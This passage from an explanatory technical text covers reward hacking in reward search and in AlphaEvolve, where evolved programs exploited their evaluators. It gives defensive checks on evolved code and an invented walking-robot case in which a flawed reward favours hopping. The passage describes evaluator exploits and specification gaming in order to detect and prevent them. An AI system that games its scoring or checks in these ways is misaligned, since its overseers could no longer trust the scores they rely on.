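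The rule can also miss exploits, because it compares the reward with the success flag and so can detect only first-level hacking. A humanoid that throws its package to the target earns a high reward and a high success rate, so it would trigger no warning. A designer can use the warnings to decide which runs to watch, but shouldn't accept or reject a reward because of them.

### Exploits of the evaluator in AlphaEvolve

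People who use AlphaEvolve have had similar problems with the programs that score its results. AlphaEvolve evolves programs instead of rewards, and usually no agent learns from the result, so these problems bear mainly on the second level of hacking. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, but that did not prevent exploits. Some candidates raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of data. Others scored slightly higher by chance, without real progress.

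A full experiment can take days, so the designers of the interface added a short test stage. Before starting the search, users run the starting program and the evaluation function in a sandbox and look at the scores and a picture of the result. A reward designer could likewise do the second check in the procedure above early, by running a few scripted policies through the goal function and correcting it before starting 40 training runs.

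Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of guidance for AlphaEvolve users, lists three risks. The search may raise one part of a combined score and ignore the rest. It may break a rule when doing so adds more to the score than the penalty subtracts. It may also find inputs for which the evaluator returns a falsely high score, for instance through rounding errors or leaked test data.

For the first two risks, the page recommends changing the weights. For the third, it recommends fixed random seeds and a test of the winner on held-out data after the experiment. The second half of that advice is essential in reinforcement learning, where a search can adapt to a fixed seed. The page also suggests several checks on the evolved code:

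- Reject programs that use functions capable of inspecting or changing the system.
- Confirm that the code outside the editable part is unchanged.
- Run the program twice on the same input and compare the outputs.
- Be suspicious of a program that finishes in microseconds, because it may contain a stored answer.
- Keep the scoring code in a file that the language model can't see.

The first, second and last of these also suit reward search, because an evolved reward is often a program that runs inside the simulator. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran their rewards in a sandbox that allowed only a few basic functions. The page reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how well these measures work. None of them would stop a robot from throwing its package, because the reward code could pass them all.

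### Accept or reject: a walking robot

The following example is invented, but it shows how the checks work together. An engineer wants a two-legged robot to walk at about 1 metre per second without damaging its joints. The goal function is the robot's average forward speed over 20 seconds, capped at 1 metre per second. After 40 training runs, the search selects this reward, with a goal score of 0.94:

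$$r = 2v + 0.5u + 0.3l.$$

Here $v$ is the forward speed (also capped at 1), $u$ is 1 if the body is upright, and $l$ is 1 if the left foot is off the ground. The engineer plans to use the reward to train a larger network for longer.

Reading the reward raises a question about the last term. Lifting a foot is part of walking, but the term covers only the left one. A robot that walks at 0.94 metres per second with its left foot raised on 40 per cent of steps earns 1.88 + 0.5 + 0.12 = 2.50 per step. A robot that hops on its right leg at the same speed earns 1.88 + 0.5 + 0.30 = 2.68. The reward therefore favours hopping, even if the hop is slightly slower. This doesn't show that the trained robot hops, so the engineer adds foot contact to the list of things to measure and sets limits for the remaining checks:

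| Check | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Script that stands on the right leg, goal score | below 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Script that hops on the right leg, goal score | below 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Winning policy, left foot on the ground | at least 40% of steps | 45% |
| Winning policy, greatest force on a leg | at most 3 times body weight | 2.6 |
| Five fresh seeds, goal score | at least 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Another learning algorithm, three seeds, goal score | at least 0.85 | 0.90 |
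| Sloping floor, three seeds, goal score | at least 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Ten times the training, goal score | at least 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Ten times the training, left foot on the ground | at least 40% of steps | 2% |
| Ten times the training, greatest force on a leg | at most 3 times body weight | 4.1 |

The hopping script scores 0.85, so a high goal score is not evidence of walking. The winning policy stays within both physical limits, and the reward also works with fresh seeds, another algorithm and a sloping floor. With ten times the training, though, the robot almost stops using its left leg, and the force on its right leg exceeds the limit. The goal score still rises from 0.94 to 0.97, so anyone who looked only at that score would think the longer training had helped.

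Two viewers who don't know the scores then watch 20 runs. They describe the original policy as limping and the retrained one as hopping in every run. The engineer rejects the reward. A single long training run could be a fluke, but the result of this one matched the prediction from the arithmetic. If a limp were acceptable, the engineer could keep the original policy, which met its limits, without training it further. The retraining used as much compute as 21 ordinary runs, about half as much as the search.

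Deleting the last term would not be enough, because the robot would then earn the same reward for walking and hopping at equal speed, and the goal function would still rank the faster gait higher. The engineer therefore changes the goal function so that a run scores zero if either foot is on the ground for less than 40 per cent of steps or the force exceeds three times body weight. To guide the early rounds, the search ranks policies that break these limits by how far they fall outside them.

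The search now uses foot contact and force to help select the reward, so they can no longer serve as held-out checks. The next winner needs a measurement that the search has not used, such as the load on the hip joints. The viewers can also lose their independence if the engineer starts a new search every time they object. If they miss one exploit in ten, and five winners in a row have exploits, they have a 41 per cent chance of passing at least one. The final check should therefore go to people who have not seen the earlier robots.
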